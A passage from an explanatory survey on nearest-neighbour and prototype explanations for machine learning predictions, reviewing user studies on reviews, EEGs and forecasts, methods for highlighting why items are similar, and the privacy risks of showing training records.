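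Adding examples does not always help experts either. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with prototypes as well. The prototypes made them more confident without significantly changing how much they relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with them. Prototypes are not the same as nearest neighbours, but the design isolates the effect of adding examples to a prediction.

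### Judging text

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. People who saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one, without the model's prediction, were not significantly more accurate.

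With the prediction alone, accuracy was 61.9%. Adding the two similar reviews raised it to 69.7%, and adding a heatmap of important words raised it to 72.5%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that highlighting words at random produced a similar gain, which weakens the evidence for examples. It estimated accuracy gains of 0.08 for examples, 0.10 for the real heatmap and 0.07 for the random one.

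Random highlights say nothing about the review, so they probably worked by making people follow the model more often. The model was right 87% of the time, so following it was usually a good idea. With the real heatmap, people followed it 78.7% of the time. If they had done so without any idea of when it was right, their expected accuracy would have been

$$0.787\times0.87+0.213\times0.13\approx0.712$$

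which is close to the 72.5% they achieved. The examples may have worked in the same way. A group that saw two randomly chosen reviews would have helped to settle the question, but there was none.

The classifier used word counts, so the experiment also provides little evidence about neighbours from a learned embedding. Comparable experiments with neighbours from a neural text classifier's hidden states are hard to find, even among recent work. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions, so expectations should be modest.

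In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples led to more appropriate reliance than feature scores, partly because people noticed when the model had also misclassified the examples. A display should therefore include misclassified neighbours and show the model's prediction for each neighbour next to the correct label.

### Reading time series

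The largest reported gain is in reading electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), eight medical professionals who were not EEG specialists sorted 100 recordings into six types, once with help from a model and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it.

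The help consisted of a similar recording, chosen from the model's prototypes, and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities. Participants may have improved just by reading the chart. A third condition with only the chart would have shown how much the recording added.

*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts agree with a model about which recordings are similar. Five EEG experts ranked four candidate matches for each of 100 recordings containing a sign of epilepsy. They ranked the nearest neighbour from the paper's own method first 47.4% of the time, the neighbour from Papernot and McDaniel's deep *k*-nearest-neighbour method 37.0%, a random recording with the same label 10.4%, and the best match from a prototype network 5.2%. The experts thus found real neighbours far more convincing than prototypes, but they did not have to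 use the matches to make a diagnosis.

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, tested whether examples help people predict what a forecasting model will do. They showed 103 participants six examples of a simple stock-price model's forecasts, then asked them to pick out that model's forecasts from three options. Participants were right 77% of the time when the examples came from the paper's own selection method and 68% when they came from an older one (p = 0.08). Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

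The examples gave an overview of the model instead of explaining a particular forecast, so they were not neighbours of an input. In separate interviews, three intensive-care clinicians found such overviews useful, but said they would need something like a heatmap to understand individual predictions. To test whether neighbours help, an experiment would need to show everyone the model's prediction and only some people the nearest neighbours as well. No published experiment on time series appears to have done this.

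### Showing why two items are close

Two photographs of seaplanes need little explanation, but the similarity between two long reviews or two sensor recordings may be impossible to see at a glance. The display then has to mark what makes them close. With mean pooling, the dot product of two embeddings splits exactly into contributions from pairs of tokens or time steps:

$$e\cdot e'=\frac{1}{n\,n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n'}h_i\cdot h'_j$$

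Suppose the input has the hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 1), and its neighbour has (0, 1) and (2, 0). The four dot products are 0, 6, 1 and 0. The input's first step and the neighbour's second together account for 6/7 of the similarity, so the display should highlight them. In a deep network, each hidden state also carries information from other positions, so other words or moments may also contribute to the similarity.

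Tang and colleagues designed their similarity measure so that the display can show which EEG channels make two recordings similar. The measure is a weighted sum of the similarities between matching channels. The method sets the weights by running a classifier on one channel at a time, with the others set to zero.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, explain a neighbour vote by contrasting neighbours from two classes. In the simplest case, with one neighbour *u* from the predicted class and one neighbour *v* from the other, feature *f* of the input *x* contributes

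$$(x_f-v_f)^2-(x_f-u_f)^2$$

Each feature's contribution is the squared difference between the input and the abnormal neighbour minus the squared difference between the input and the normal one. The contributions add up to the difference between the two squared distances. For example, a normal heartbeat (0, 1, 5, 1, 0, 0) might have a normal neighbour (0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0) and an abnormal one (0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1). The peak contributes 9 − 1 = 8 and the last two steps contribute 1 each, so the peak's height supplies 80% of the evidence for "normal". The steps where all three beats agree contribute nothing, although they make the two normal beats look alike. Comparing the input with only the normal neighbour could not show which similarities matter for the prediction.

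The full method averages over several such pairs. Bley and colleagues tested it by removing features, starting with those it scored as most important, and checking how soon the vote changed. It beat SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 9 of 11 datasets. It takes about as long as running the classifier twice. The datasets were tables of measurements and small medical images, not text or time series. If the vote uses embeddings, the method scores embedding dimensions, which readers can't interpret, so a further step must trace the scores back through the encoder to words or time steps.

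Showing a neighbour from the predicted class beside one from another class also gives the reader an alternative to consider. *PCNN* (2023) reports that neighbours from several probable classes made both people and AI systems more accurate at telling similar kinds of image apart. For time series, Native Guide also tests whether copying part of the other class's neighbour into the input changes the prediction.

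Two series may need aligning before a reader can compare them. DTW supplies the matching points, and the display can draw lines between them or shift one series to line up the peaks. If it shifts a series, it should show by how much, since the model may treat an early peak and a late one differently. Simplifying the curves could also help. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) favours series redrawn with fewer segments over the originals. Among other things, it measures how often the classifier gives a simplified series the same label as the original, which is worth checking before showing one to a user.

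### The privacy cost

When a model's users are shown neighbours, they see real training records. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that this can expose personal information. Methods that need only the input and the model's predictions mostly avoid this risk. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis or a distinctive anecdote can identify someone.

The closest matches also reveal the most about people in the training data. If someone enters an acquaintance's heart trace and gets an identical one back, they learn that the acquaintance was in the training data, and they may learn the diagnosis too. Users could even collect all the training records. At five neighbours per query, 50,000 records would take at least 10,000 queries, which a program sending one per second could finish in under three hours.

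Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one record, but they leave its effect on the explanations to future work. Differential privacy is hard to reconcile with showing a real neighbour, which depends entirely on one record, and fits better with artificial examples that resemble the training data.

A hospital could instead limit the display to staff who already have access to the records, or search only the records of patients who consented, though the neighbours would then be less similar on average. Searching a separate public collection protects the training data completely, but the model never trained on those examples, so they cannot have influenced it.
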